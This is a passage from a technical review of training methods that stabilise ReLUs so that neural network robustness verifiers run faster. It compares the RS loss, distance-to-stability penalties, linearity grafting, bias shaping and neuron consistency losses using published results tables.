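The RS loss also has a larger gradient with respect to whichever bound is nearer to zero. Its gradients with respect to l and u are −u·(1 − tanh²(1 + u·l)) and −l·(1 − tanh²(1 + u·l)), so their sizes are in the ratio u to |l|. With u = 2 and l = −0.2, the gradient for l is ten times as large as the one for u (1.42 against 0.14 in size), and the loss moves the ReLU towards being always on.

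The penalty keeps acting after the ReLU becomes stable. With bounds l = 0 and u = 2, its gradient with respect to l is still −0.84, so training keeps raising l, and the effect fades only when u·l reaches about 2. The resulting margin is useful because the verifier will later work on boxes around images outside the training set.

The RS loss can fall without any ReLUs becoming stable. For example, dividing a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by ten shrinks its bounds from (2, −2) to (0.2, −0.2) and lowers the loss from 0.995 to −0.744, but the ReLU remains unstable. The bounds are guaranteed to have the same sign only when the loss is below −tanh(1), about −0.762. It is therefore worth tracking the number of unstable ReLUs as well as the loss.

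### Computing the bounds during training

The penalty uses l and u for every ReLU at every training step, so these bounds must be quick to compute. They must also be differentiable so that the gradient can pass through them to the weights. Naive interval arithmetic meets both requirements and takes only matrix multiplications. To get the upper bound on a pre-activation, the program multiplies each positive weight by the upper bound of its input and each negative weight by the lower bound, then adds the bias. For the lower bound, it swaps the two input bounds. It then replaces any negative bound with zero to account for the ReLU before moving to the next layer.

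Naive interval arithmetic treats terms that share an input as independent, as it did in the three-ReLU example. Xiao and colleagues recover some of the lost precision, and illustrate how with an input x between 0 and 1 and two ReLUs whose outputs the network adds together:

y = ReLU(x + 2) + ReLU(−x + 2)

The first pre-activation lies between 2 and 3 and the second between 1 and 2, so naive interval arithmetic puts y between 3 and 5. But both lower bounds are positive, so both ReLUs are on over the whole region. Then y = (x + 2) + (−x + 2), and the x terms cancel, leaving exactly 4.

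Their improved interval arithmetic does this for whole layers. Wherever a ReLU's lower bound is positive, the program multiplies that ReLU's outgoing weights by its incoming weights before computing any intervals, so that terms in the same earlier variable can cancel. For the remaining ReLUs, it uses the naive intervals. It repeats this layer by layer back to the input.

The improved bounds take more computation than the naive ones. Bounding layer k requires a number of matrix-matrix products proportional to k, so the total grows with the square of the network's depth. The naive method needs only matrix-vector products. The improved bounds also use more memory. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues cut the batch size from 128 images to 16 when they used the improved bounds, and they went back to the naive ones for their larger networks.

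Both methods can overestimate the range of a pre-activation but never underestimate it, so if a ReLU can switch, its computed bounds straddle zero and the penalty applies. If training reduces the estimated number of unstable ReLUs to 100, the true number is at most 100. However, some stable ReLUs are wrongly counted as unstable, and the penalty constrains them for no benefit. This never happens in the first layer, because the bounds on a linear function over a box are exact. In the three-layer MNIST networks, nearly all of the wrongly counted ReLUs were in the third layer.

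Training with the penalty can make even loose bounds reasonably accurate. For a six-layer MNIST network, the penalty reduced the naive count of unstable ReLUs from 835.8 to 150.3. The verifier counted 119.5 in the penalised network, so the naive estimate was only about a quarter too high. The verifier's count is still the one to report, and *Code for Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2019) includes a script that extracts it from the verifier's log.

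*Training for Verification* (Xu, Mozumder and colleagues, 2024) paired the RS loss with six ways of estimating the bounds. Two of them record pre-activations at sample points, one using the training batch itself and the other using points drawn from the boxes around those images. The other four propagate whole regions through the network, using naive intervals, symbolic intervals (which keep each bound as a formula for as long as possible), and two versions of a tighter method based on linear relaxation. The sampling estimates err towards bounds that are too narrow, so a ReLU that switches only at unsampled points looks stable and receives no penalty.

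Xu's team also tried two other stabilising methods with the same six estimators, making 18 combinations in all, and ran three verifiers on the trained networks. They report up to five times as many solved problems and speedups of up to 14 times, without loss of test accuracy. These are the best results over the whole study, so they don't measure the effect of the RS loss alone.

Liu and colleagues also object that the bounds change with the perturbation radius, so a network trained with the RS loss at one radius may be slow to verify at another. For example, the earlier first-layer ReLU with z₀ = 0.5 and S = 4 is stable at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.2 its bounds are −0.3 and 1.3, which make it unstable. The objection applies mainly to larger radii, because a smaller box lies inside the original one, and any ReLU that is stable on the original box is also stable on the smaller one. The simplest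 precaution is to train with the largest radius to be verified.

### How much time the RS loss saved

Xiao and colleagues trained two networks for each dataset and radius. The control used the training and weight pruning from the previous section, plus ReLU pruning, which removes ReLUs that are nearly always on or nearly always off. The other network had all of this plus the RS loss. The MILP verifier had 120 seconds per image. Each of the first three result columns gives the average number of unstable ReLUs per image, followed by the average solve time.

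| | Control | RS loss, naive bounds | RS loss, improved bounds | Solve speedup, improved bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 278.2; 6.43 s | 158.3; 0.96 s | 101.0; 0.49 s | 13× |
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 198.3; 9.41 s | 217.2; 8.50 s | 108.4; 1.13 s | 8× |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 160.9; 11.80 s | 179.0; 6.43 s | 101.5; 2.78 s | 4× |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 360.0; 21.75 s | 170.1; 6.30 s | 234.3; 13.50 s | 1.6× |

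The penalty made verification 4 to 13 times faster on MNIST and lowered test accuracy by less than half a point. On CIFAR-10, verification was 1.6 to 3.7 times faster. The 3.7 times speedup was at the larger radius of 8/255, where the penalty also lowered accuracy by about ten points. Each figure comes from a single pair of networks, so it is unclear how much the results would change with another random seed.

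The speedups cover only the solving step, and on these networks the build step often takes longer. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, the RS loss cut the build time from 9.61 seconds to 4.98. Total time, including both steps, fell from 16.0 seconds to 5.5, a speedup of about 3, compared with 13 for solving alone. The total speedup was 3.0 at ε = 0.2, 2.4 at ε = 0.3, and 1.3 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. For the six-layer MNIST network trained with the RS loss, building took 157 seconds on average and solving took 0.27. For networks already trained with the penalty, a faster bounding method would probably save more time than further reducing the number of unstable ReLUs.

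The time limit has the opposite effect on the speedups. On MNIST, timeouts count as 120 seconds each and make up more than half of the control's average solve time at every radius. A longer limit would raise the control's average more than the penalised network's, so the solve speedups would probably be larger.

The quality of the bounds during training mattered a lot. At ε = 0.2 and 0.3 on MNIST, the networks trained with naive bounds ended up with more unstable ReLUs than the control, which is odd if the penalty applies to every unstable ReLU. The flat part of the tanh curve may explain this. Looser bounds make u·l more negative, which keeps the loss high but shrinks the gradient, so a ReLU with badly overestimated bounds may get almost no gradient from the penalty. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the naive bounds did better than the improved ones on both counts but gave lower test accuracy (57.8%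 against 61.1%), so the penalty may have acted more strongly there.

The number of unstable ReLUs also predicts solve time imperfectly. The control at ε = 0.3 had far fewer than the control at ε = 0.1 (160.9 versus 278.2) but took almost twice as long. Xiao and colleagues noticed that some queries were slow even with few yes/no variables, but did not establish why.

### Penalising the distance to stability

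A more recent penalty avoids the flat region altogether. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, uses

min(max(−l, 0), max(u, 0))

averaged over all ReLUs in the network. For a stable ReLU, one of the two terms is zero and so is the penalty. For an unstable ReLU, the penalty is the distance from zero to the nearer bound, which is how far that bound has to move before the ReLU becomes stable. The bounds (2, 1), (0.5, −0.5) and (2, −2) give 0, 0.5 and 2.

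The gradient acts only on the bound nearer to zero, lowering it if it is u and raising it if it is l. When the two are equally near, either choice or any mixture is valid. Training pushes equally hard on every unstable ReLU, however wide its bounds. For a first-layer ReLU, the penalty equals εS − |z₀|, the amount by which the stability condition |z₀| ≥ εS fails.

Tsay criticises the RS loss for not accounting for the distance to stability. This is a little too strong, since the RS loss does push harder on the nearer bound. The more important difference from the distance penalty is that the RS loss's push disappears for very unstable ReLUs. The RS loss has one advantage: it builds up a margin after a ReLU becomes stable, whereas the distance penalty stops exactly at zero.

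The experiments test surrogate models for optimisation rather than robustness. A surrogate model is a small network that approximates an expensive function, so that a MILP solver can search for the input with the lowest output. The encoding is the same as in a MILP verifier, but the region is the function's entire domain instead of a small box around one image. Tsay trained networks with two, three or five hidden layers on standard test functions (Himmelblau, Peaks and Ackley) and minimised each network's output with Gurobi, with a limit of 1,800 seconds. Both penalties used naive interval bounds and the same three penalty weights (10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ and 10⁻²). The table shows the average number of unstable ReLUs and the solve time for the five-layer networks with a penalty weight of 10⁻³.

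| | ReLUs | No penalty | RS loss | Distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Himmelblau, 2 inputs | 125 | 125.0; over 1,800 s | 123.0; over 1,800 s | 53.7; 0.74 s |
| Peaks, 2 inputs | 125 | 124.9; over 1,800 s | 115.0; 1,774 s | 67.4; 0.57 s |
| Ackley, 2 inputs | 125 | 125.0; over 1,800 s | 122.1; over 1,800 s | 83.3; 35.7 s |
| Ackley, 5 inputs | 250 | 249.9; over 1,800 s | 243.7; over 1,800 s | 64.8; 0.35 s |

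The distance penalty does much better, but the comparison is not quite fair to the RS loss, because equal weights do not make the two penalties equally strong. On the five-layer networks with two inputs, the distance penalty at this weight raised the test error to 1.34 times that of the unpenalised network, while the RS loss left it unchanged. Even at the highest weight, the RS loss did not reduce accuracy (0.95 times the error), so it could have been increased further. Since Tsay averages over ReLUs, the highest weight is 8 × 10⁻⁵ per ReLU in a network with 125 of them. Xiao's team used 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per ReLU on MNIST at ε = 0.1, although the prediction losses differ too much for an exact comparison. The RS loss did help on some smaller networks. With three layers of 50 ReLUs on the five-input Ackley function, the highest weight cut the solve time from 1,364 seconds to 221.

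I doubt that a higher weight would close the gap, though. The pre-activation bounds are likely to be wide over a function's whole domain, and the gradient of the RS loss shrinks exponentially as the magnitude of u·l grows. For a ReLU with bounds of ±3, multiplying the weight by 100 raises the gradient from about one millionth to one ten-thousandth. Tsay also attributes the poor results to a weak gradient signal. One could check this by raising the weight of the RS loss until it reduces accuracy as much as the distance penalty does, and then comparing the solve times.

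Tsay did not test the distance penalty on robustness queries, so it is less clear how much of its advantage would carry over to them. Their boxes are small, so fewer ReLUs should fall in the flat region, and the RS loss already works reasonably well on these queries. Stability also means something different in the two settings. A ReLU that is stable over the whole domain is either always on or always off, so it adds no non-linearity to the network. On the Himmelblau function, the highest penalty weight left 28 of 125 ReLUs unstable, so the network computes a function that 28 ReLUs and some linear terms could express. Much of the speedup therefore comes from learning a simpler function. In a robustness query, a ReLU can be always on around one image and always off around another, so it can be stable in every query and still make the network non-linear.

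Simplifying the function need not reduce accuracy if the network was larger than necessary. Tsay also trained networks for a planning problem in which a company chooses which of 50 possible facilities to open before it knows customer demand. The network predicts the distribution of later costs. In networks with five hidden layers, the distance penalty at its highest weight reduced the number of unstable ReLUs from 125 to about 30, the solve time from 702 seconds to 0.34, and the prediction error by about 7%. With 75 facilities, the solve time fell from 1,395 seconds to 0.35 and the error again fell slightly. Tsay left the RS loss out of this experiment because it had failed to make the networks tractable in nearly all the earlier experiments.

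The same paper helps to explain why the number of unstable ReLUs doesn't determine the solve time. Tsay tested two further penalties. One is the average width of the bounds, u − l. The other is the relaxation gap, the difference between the network's true output at a training point and the most extreme output that the linear relaxation allows there. These are the results for the five-layer network on the two-input Ackley function, with each penalty at the lowest weight:

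| Penalty | Unstable ReLUs | Relaxation gap over the domain | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to stability | 101.2 | 12.68 | 492 s |
| Bound width | 99.3 | 8.54 | 470 s |
| Relaxation gap | 125.0 | 0.02 | 592 s |
| Bound width and relaxation gap | 99.8 | about 0 | 2.5 s |

Three of these networks have about 100 unstable ReLUs, but the solver is nearly 200 times faster on one of them than on the other two. A tight relaxation isn't sufficient either, since the network trained with only the relaxation-gap penalty was the slowest of the four to solve. Fast solving seems to require both fewer ReLUs to branch on and a relaxation tight enough to close each case early. Training for both is slow because it requires solving a linear program at each step. It took 4 to 10 times as long as training without a penalty, compared with 1.5 to 3 times for the distance penalty and the RS loss.

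## Other ways to keep ReLUs in one state

Training with a stability penalty requires bounds for every ReLU at every step, and the bounds that are fastest to compute get looser with each layer. Other methods keep the bounds out of the loss. Some replace a ReLU with a linear function, such as zero or the identity, so that the verifier never branches on it. Others shift biases during training or compare ReLU states at two nearby inputs.

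### Replacing ReLUs that rarely switch

Xiao and colleagues use a procedure they call ReLU pruning. They run the training images through a trained network and count how many turn each ReLU on. A ReLU that is on for every training image can be replaced with the identity, and one that is always off with zero, without changing the network's output on those images. They also replace ReLUs that are nearly always in one state, using zero for those that are on for fewer than 10% of the images and the identity for those that are off for fewer than 10%.

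The second step does change the network a little. Suppose a ReLU is on for 4% of the images, with an average output of 0.3 on those. Replacing it with zero removes that output and changes nothing on the other 96%. The replacement makes more than 4% of the verifier's queries easier, because a ReLU that is off at the centre of a box can still be on elsewhere in the box.

ReLU pruning needs only one pass over the training set. On the MNIST network that already had an L1 penalty and weight pruning, it raised the verified rate at ε = 0.1 from 89.13% to 91.58%. The average solve time and the number of unstable ReLUs per image both fell by about 45%, from 11.71 seconds to 6.43 and from 502.7 to 278.2. Test accuracy fell from 98.99% to 98.94%, and attack accuracy fell from 95.38% to 95.12%. Because attack accuracy didn't rise, the extra proofs probably come from queries that used to time out.

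### Fitting a line instead

Zero and the identity are two particular linear functions of the pre-activation z. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Linearity Grafting*, replace a ReLU with a·z + b and let training choose a and b. They start from an adversarially trained network and give each ReLU two scores. The instability score is its rank by the number of images around which α,β-CROWN finds it unstable. The significance score is its rank by the size of the gradient at its output, a rough measure of how much the network relies on it. They then pick the ReLUs with the highest value of

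γ × instability − significance

and lower γ from 2 to 0 as they go, so the first picks are mostly very unstable and the last ones mostly insignificant. After the replacement, they train a, b and all the weights for another 100 epochs.

The table shows the effect of replacing half of the ReLUs in four networks. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. The radius is 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for the others, and α,β-CROWN had 300 seconds for each of 1,000 images.

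| | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Verified rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 layers | 99.3% → 98.7% | 97.1% → 92.7% | 0.1% → 82.3% |
| SVHN, 7 layers | 89.7% → 78.8% | 75.7% → 63.9% | 16.7% → 57.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 80.0% → 74.1% | 62.2% → 58.8% | 37.4% → 50.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 84.9% → 62.2% | 68.1% → 47.7% | 1.3% → 39.1% |

The verified rate rose in every case, but attack accuracy fell. In the last row, at most 68.1% of images were robust before grafting and at most 47.7% afterwards. So the verifier can prove far more, but about a network that is less accurate and possibly less robust. The MNIST result is much better, because the verified rate rose by 82 points while accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

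Which ReLUs are replaced matters more than whether a fitted line replaces them. On the four-layer CIFAR-10 network, replacing the same kind of ReLUs with zero instead of a fitted line lowered the verified rate by two points, to 48.4%, and accuracy by 0.9 points. On the seven-layer network, Chen and colleagues compared ways of choosing the ReLUs. Picking the least significant ones kept accuracy at 82.4% but left the verified rate at 2.1%. Picking the most unstable ones gave an accuracy of 59.4% and a verified rate of 38.7%. The combined score gave 62.2% and 39.1%, so taking significance into account recovered about three points of accuracy and barely changed the verified rate.

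Grafting can also be combined with other methods. Chen and colleagues added the RS loss on the four-layer network, which raised the verified rate from 50.4% to 51.9% and accuracy from 74.1% to 76.0%. Without the RS loss, the full grafting procedure took 1.13 hours on this network, while adversarial training alone took 0.39 hours. Certified training, which computes the loss from bounds on the network's output, took 16.26 hours. Its verified rate was about three points lower than grafting's, and its accuracy was 58.0%.

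Xu and colleagues object that a network that mixes ReLUs and linear units needs special treatment from the verifier, and Chen and colleagues had to add support for it to α,β-CROWN. In principle, the linear units can be rewritten as ReLUs. If z never falls below −M on the inputs of interest, then ReLU(z + M) − M equals z there, and this ReLU is always on. The next layer can absorb the constant M along with a and b, which leaves an ordinary ReLU network. In a convolutional layer, many ReLUs share one bias, so the conversion would require an extra layer or a dense version of the convolution.

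### Which ReLUs to replace

Counting how often a ReLU is unstable ignores how much it loosens the bounds. A ReLU with bounds −0.1 and 0.1 and another with bounds −3 and 3 are both unstable and may both need a split, but the upper line in the linear relaxation is at most 0.05 above the first ReLU and as much as 1.5 above the second. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, therefore score a ReLU by the width of its bounds multiplied by the size of its outgoing weight. If the outgoing weights are 1 and 0.5, the scores are 0.2 and 3. The score counts only weights that lead to ReLUs already selected in the next layer, so selection starts at the last layer and works backwards.

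Han and Kim also offer an explanation of why grafting helps. A linear function needs no relaxation, so replacing a ReLU with one removes the ReLU's slack from every later bound. They state that replacing unstable ReLUs with lines of slope at most 1 cannot raise the network's Lipschitz constant within the box. That is plausible for an upper bound computed from the weights, but it can fail for the exact constant. For example, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always zero. If we replace the first ReLU with x/2, the output becomes x/2 − ReLU(x), which has slope 1/2 for negative x and −1/2 for positive x. A simple bound that adds up the absolute slopes falls from 2 to 1.5, but the true constant rises from 0 to 0.5, so the network becomes more sensitive. Retraining may repair this, but confirming that requires testing the final network.

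The same paper proposes a new stability penalty, the slope loss, based on the slope of the upper line in the relaxation, s = u/(u − l). This slope is 1 for a ReLU that is always on and 0 for one that is always off. Bounds of (2, −2) and (0.2, −0.2) both give s = 1/2, so training can't reduce this penalty just by shrinking a ReLU's weights, as it can with the RS loss. Han and Kim intend the penalty to push s away from 1/2 in either direction. But their published formula, 1 − tanh(2(1 − s)²), falls steadily as s goes from 1 to 0, so it pushes every ReLU towards off. Replacing 1 − s with 1 − 2s would give the intended behaviour, so the formula probably contains a misprint.

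### Shifting biases and pruning during training

Xu and colleagues compared the RS loss with two methods of their own that act on the network directly every few training batches. Both need estimates of l and u, but neither needs to backpropagate through them.

Bias shaping ranks the unstable ReLUs by the distance from zero to the nearer bound and selects the closest few percent. It then shifts each one's bias by that distance. If the bounds are −0.2 and 2.2, it adds 0.2 to the bias, which makes the bounds 0 and 2.4. Tsay's penalty uses the same distance, but bias shaping removes it in one step. Later training steps can make the ReLU unstable again, so the procedure repeats throughout training.

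Stable pruning removes ReLUs by setting their weights and biases to zero, then relies on further training to recover the lost accuracy. It ranks unstable ReLUs by u alone, because a ReLU with a small u has only small outputs in the box. An introductory example in the paper uses a different rule, which treats a ReLU with bounds −0.2 and 2.2 as 0.2 away from stable and prunes it, although it is on over most of its range. Implementations should follow the algorithm's rule, which gives this ReLU a distance of 2.2.

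The comparison covers three networks, each trained with five random seeds, and three verifiers (α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and nnenum), which all combine bounding with branching. Each network was tested on 50 robustness queries with a 300-second limit. Xu and colleagues first found that verifiers could solve 89% of the 2022 competition benchmarks within 30 seconds, mostly by coarse bounding or a quick attack. To get harder queries, they chose radii near the point where the number of proofs equals the number of counterexamples.

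| Network | Largest gain in stable ReLUs without losing accuracy | Gains on the verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | RS loss with naive intervals, 26 points | MN-BaB 14 times faster with the same method; α,β-CROWN solved 1.67 times as many queries with bias shaping, for 1 point of accuracy |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 | RS loss with symbolic intervals, 55 points | nnenum up to 5 times faster |
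| CIFAR-10, convolutional | stable pruning, about 1 point | α,β-CROWN modestly faster |

MN-BaB solved all 50 queries on both MNIST networks even without stabilising, so stabilising could only make it faster. Its speedup on the smaller network reached more than 30 times when stabilising lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

The RS loss did best overall when accuracy had to stay the same. This is fairly strong evidence in its favour, because Xu and colleagues tuned their own two methods for these networks but took the weight of the RS loss from earlier work. The best bound estimator depended on the network and the verifier. The most precise one, which optimises a linear relaxation, made training with the RS loss more than five times slower and was too slow to use on the convolutional network.

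Two features of the study limit how far its results generalize. First, the researchers count a task as "solved" even when the verifier finds a counterexample, and they report test accuracy but not attack accuracy, so a method could score well by making counterexamples easier to find. Second, each verification task ran on a single processor core with 8 GB of memory, an unusual setup for α,β-CROWN. The speedups on a graphics processor could be quite different.

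The gain on CIFAR-10 was small because nearly all the ReLUs were already stable before any intervention. The radii there were between 0.0018 and 0.0026, less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

### Comparing ReLU states at nearby inputs

Liu and colleagues avoid bounds altogether. Their method, neuron behaviour consistency, compares a training image x with one other input x′ in the box around it. Ideally the loss would count the ReLUs whose pre-activations have the same sign at both inputs. As with the sign test behind the RS loss, such a count provides no useful gradient, so they use a smooth substitute. For each hidden layer, let v be the list of pre-activations at x and v′ the list at x′. The cosine similarity of v and v′ is 1 when the two lists are proportional and falls as they diverge. The full loss is

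prediction loss − β × [sum over hidden layers of cos(v, v′)/γ − KL(f(x), f(x′))]

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predicted class probabilities differ between the two inputs. The number γ is 2 for the smallest hidden layer, 4 for the next smallest and so on, so the penalty is weakest where there are most ReLUs. Before each update, ten gradient steps search the box for an x′ that makes the bracket as small as possible. The cost is therefore similar to that of adversarial training with a ten-step search.

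Cosine similarity only roughly measures whether signs match. If a layer's pre-activations are (10, 0.1) at x and (10, −0.1) at x′, the cosine is 0.9998, although the second ReLU has switched. If they are (1, 1) and (10, 1), the cosine is only 0.77, although both ReLUs stay on. Large pre-activations affect the cosine most, but ReLUs with pre-activations near zero are most likely to switch. The search also checks only a few points in the box and can miss a ReLU that switches elsewhere. But scaling all the weights and biases in a layer leaves the cosine unchanged, so training can't lower this penalty just by shrinking them. The loss also lacks the flat region that weakens the RS loss when bounds are wide.

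Liu and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with α,β-CROWN as the only verifier and a single random seed. The baselines were standard adversarial training, the RS loss, and TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output. The largest gain came on an MNIST network with six hidden layers and about two million parameters, trained at ε = 0.3 and verified at ε = 0.2 with a limit of 120 seconds:

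| | TRADES | Adversarial training | RS loss | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Attack accuracy | 96.1% | 95.5% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Stable ReLUs | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.3% | 68.7% |
| Verified rate | 2.3% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 46.3% |

All four networks resist the attack about equally well, so the difference in verified rate most likely comes from how often the verifier finishes. At ε = 0.3, the verifier proved nothing about any of them, even though 52.5% of the ReLUs in the consistency network were still stable.

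### Was the RS loss a fair baseline?

The RS loss column in this table looks suspicious, because a method designed to stabilise ReLUs produced fewer stable ones than plain adversarial training. Xiao and colleagues trained a network of nearly the same design with the RS loss and proved 89.1% of images robust at ε = 0.2 and 59.6% at ε = 0.3, also with a 120-second limit, while Liu's team got 1.5% and 0%. The experiments differ in that Xiao's networks also had an L1 penalty and both kinds of pruning, the one verified at 0.2 was trained at 0.2, and their accuracy was lower (98.2% and 97.5%). Still, the gap in results suggests that Liu's RS loss was too weak for this network. Wide bounds in a deep network could have had the same effect by putting most ReLUs in the flat region of the loss.

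The remaining results fit this reading. Liu and colleagues report that the RS loss matched or beat consistency at ε = 0.1 and 0.2 on two Fashion-MNIST networks with three hidden layers. On the second of these networks at ε = 0.3, the verified rate was 30.0% with the RS loss and 17.4% with consistency. On the six-layer network, consistency had much higher verified rates than the RS loss, with 63.3% against 27.1% at ε = 0.1 and 42.4% against 0.8% at ε = 0.2, but its test accuracy was nearly five points lower.

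On CIFAR-10 they also compared networks of similar accuracy, which is a better test. For the smallest network, at about 69% accuracy, the verifier proved 92 of 200 images robust with consistency and 89 with the RS loss, a difference too small to tell the methods apart. For the largest network, at about 77%, it proved 51 and 5. The gap in attack accuracy was much smaller (66.7% against 61.2%), so most of the extra proofs probably come from easier verification. In another pair, at 75% accuracy, the verifier proved 66 images robust with consistency and 3 with the RS loss. But the RS network's attack accuracy was only 26.4%, compared with 56.1% for the consistency network, so much of the difference in proofs reflects a real difference in robustness.

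Liu and colleagues criticise the RS loss for depending on the training radius and for the extra computation needed to bound every ReLU. But the ten-step search in their own method also adds computation, and Xu and colleagues found that naive intervals add little training time on small networks. The experiments by Liu's team don't really test the objection about the radius, because they verified each network only at the training radius or a smaller one, where the objection matters little. Their search for x′ also uses a fixed radius, so the same objection could apply to consistency at larger radii.

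The two losses may work best together. On the six-layer MNIST network, training for 200 epochs with the RS loss and then 200 with both losses raised the verified rate at ε = 0.2 from 1.5% to 88.5% and lowered accuracy by 0.5 points. The consistency loss alone gave a verified rate of 46.3%. Combining consistency with adversarial training was less reliable. On one of the smaller MNIST networks, it reduced accuracy by 5.7 points and accuracy under attack at ε = 0.3 by 21.6 points, without producing more proofs.

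Liu and colleagues also claim to match or beat certified training, based on 50 queries per dataset. On MNIST, their certified network, trained with the SABR method, had 89.25% accuracy and a 22% verified rate at ε = 0.1. For the same radius, Xiao and colleagues list a 2018 certified-training result with 99.0% accuracy and 96.6% of images proved robust, so the SABR training probably went wrong. On CIFAR-10, the difference was 27 proofs against 25.

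### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on how much training is possible. ReLU pruning needs only the finished network and its training images, so it is the natural method to try first on a network that someone else trained. Grafting requires fine-tuning. Consistency can also be applied through fine-tuning, as Liu and colleagues did with an ordinary trained classifier in their matched-accuracy comparison. Bias shaping and stable pruning make abrupt changes that need further training to repair.

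When full training is possible, the computation per step depends mostly on what the training already includes. Naive intervals need so little computation that they can be added to almost any procedure. A ten-step search for x′ makes ordinary training several times slower, but adds proportionately less time to training that is already adversarial. Optimised linear relaxations make training take five times as long, which is hard to justify when faster estimates often did as well or better.

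The case for consistency over the RS loss is stronger in deeper networks. With two or three hidden layers, the RS loss performs about as well, and it penalises every ReLU that can switch anywhere in the box. With six convolutional and dense layers at a large radius, interval bounds may be too loose to provide a useful gradient, whereas comparing two inputs doesn't depend on bounds. The RS loss can still work well in a deep network if the radius is small. Xu and colleagues got their largest gain in stable ReLUs from it on six layers of 256 units, at radii of at most 0.02.

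Whether training for stability makes sense also depends on the size of the region. In very small boxes, most ReLUs are already stable, so there is little to gain. For a property that covers the whole input space, consistency would penalise any difference in ReLU states between two inputs, which pushes the network towards being linear. Replacing selected ReLUs is more suitable there, because it removes a chosen number of them and leaves the others free to switch. A replaced ReLU is also linear on every region, so the benefit remains if someone later needs a proof at a larger radius.

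## Setting the strength and checking the saving on the verifier in use

The stability penalty in the training loss is multiplied by a weight that sets how much accuracy training gives up for stable ReLUs. If the weight is too low, the verifier still times out. If it is too high, training holds ReLUs in one state even where the network needs both, which Xiao and colleagues warn can lower true robustness and the verified rate as well as accuracy.

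### Sweeping the weight

No formula gives the right weight, so finding it means training several networks that differ only in the weight, including one with weight zero, and plotting test accuracy, attack accuracy, the number of unstable ReLUs and the solve time against the weight. Unstable ReLUs and solve time should fall as the weight rises. The two accuracies usually stay level for a while and then drop, and the weight to pick is the highest one before either drops.

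Xiao's team trained six networks with different weights on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and verified each on all 10,000 test images. The table shows three. Values marked "about" are calculated from ratios and differences in the paper.

| Weight of the RS loss | 0 (control) | 0.00012 | 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable ReLUs per image | 278.2 | 101.0 | about 45 |
| Average solve time | 6.43 s | 0.49 s | about 0.10 s |
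| Test accuracy | 98.94% | 98.68% | about 97.9% |

At weight 0.0005, the network had 16% as many unstable ReLUs as the control, the verifier was 65 times faster, and accuracy was 1.00 point lower. Xiao's team chose 0.00012 for their main experiments, and the timings support that choice. Over the whole test set, raising the weight from 0 to 0.00012 saves about 16.5 hours of solving and lowers accuracy by 0.26 points. Raising it further to 0.0005 saves about one more hour and lowers accuracy by another 0.74 points. Building the constraints takes about 14 hours at 0.00012, so saving that extra hour would barely reduce the total time.

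Timeouts are another reason to stop there. The verifier timed out on 2.87% of images for the control but on only 0.05%, or five images, at weight 0.00012. Faster verification can raise the verified rate only by resolving timeouts, so a heavier penalty could add at most 0.05 percentage points unless it also made the network more robust. The timeout rate is therefore worth adding to the plot as a fifth curve.

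It can be hard to tell where accuracy begins to fall, because an accuracy near 99% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.1 points, and random seeds add further variation. The drop of 0.26 points could be partly chance, but a drop of a full point is almost certainly real. Xiao's team also picked the weights by their effect on test accuracy, which makes the reported accuracies slightly optimistic. Choosing them on a separate validation set avoids this.

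Testing several weights for the RS loss needn't take a full training run for each. On CIFAR-10, Xiao's team added the loss only in the last 20% of training, and found that doing the same on MNIST made little difference. One could therefore train a single network for the first 80% and finish it once for each weight. Testing six weights would then take about as long as two full training runs.

The chosen penalty weight doesn't carry over to other tasks. The search gave 0.0001 to 0.00012 on MNIST, 0.001 on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 and 0.002 at 8/255. Code that averages the penalty over ReLUs instead of summing it needs a much larger weight. On Xiao's MNIST network, with about 4,800 ReLUs, a weight of 0.00012 on the sum equals about 0.58 on the average.

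### A higher verified rate on a worse classifier

The penalty raised the verified rate most on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, where it also lowered accuracy the most. The verifier had a time limit of 120 seconds per image. In the table, each correctly classified image counts as a proof, a timeout or a counterexample, so those three rows add up to the test accuracy.

| | Control | RS loss, improved bounds | RS loss, naive bounds |
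|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 50.69% | 40.45% | 46.19% |
| Proved robust | 7.09% | 20.27% | 18.90% |
| Timed out | 26.37% | 2.47% | 7.17% |
| Counterexample found | 17.23% | 17.71% | 20.12% |
| Attack accuracy | 31.28% | 26.78% | 29.66% |
| Unstable ReLUs per image | 665.9 | 54.2 | 277.8 |
| Build and solve time | 156.2 s | 61.2 s | 57.3 s |

With the improved bounds, the verified rate nearly tripled. Xiao and colleagues attribute this mainly to speed, which let the verifier finish far more proofs within the time limit. The other rows support this explanation, since the timeout rate fell by 23.9 points while the gradient attack succeeded on more images than before. The penalised network is robust on at most 22.74% of images, compared with at most 31.28% for the control, so the control may well be more robust.

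But the fall in timeouts overstates the speedup. A misclassified image needs no proof, since the unchanged image is already a counterexample, and the penalised network misclassifies 10.24% more of the test set. So a net 10 points of the 24-point fall could come from the extra misclassifications. A fairer measure is the timeout rate among correctly classified images, which fell from 52% to 6%. This is still a large improvement, although the images the weaker classifier gets right may also be easier to verify.

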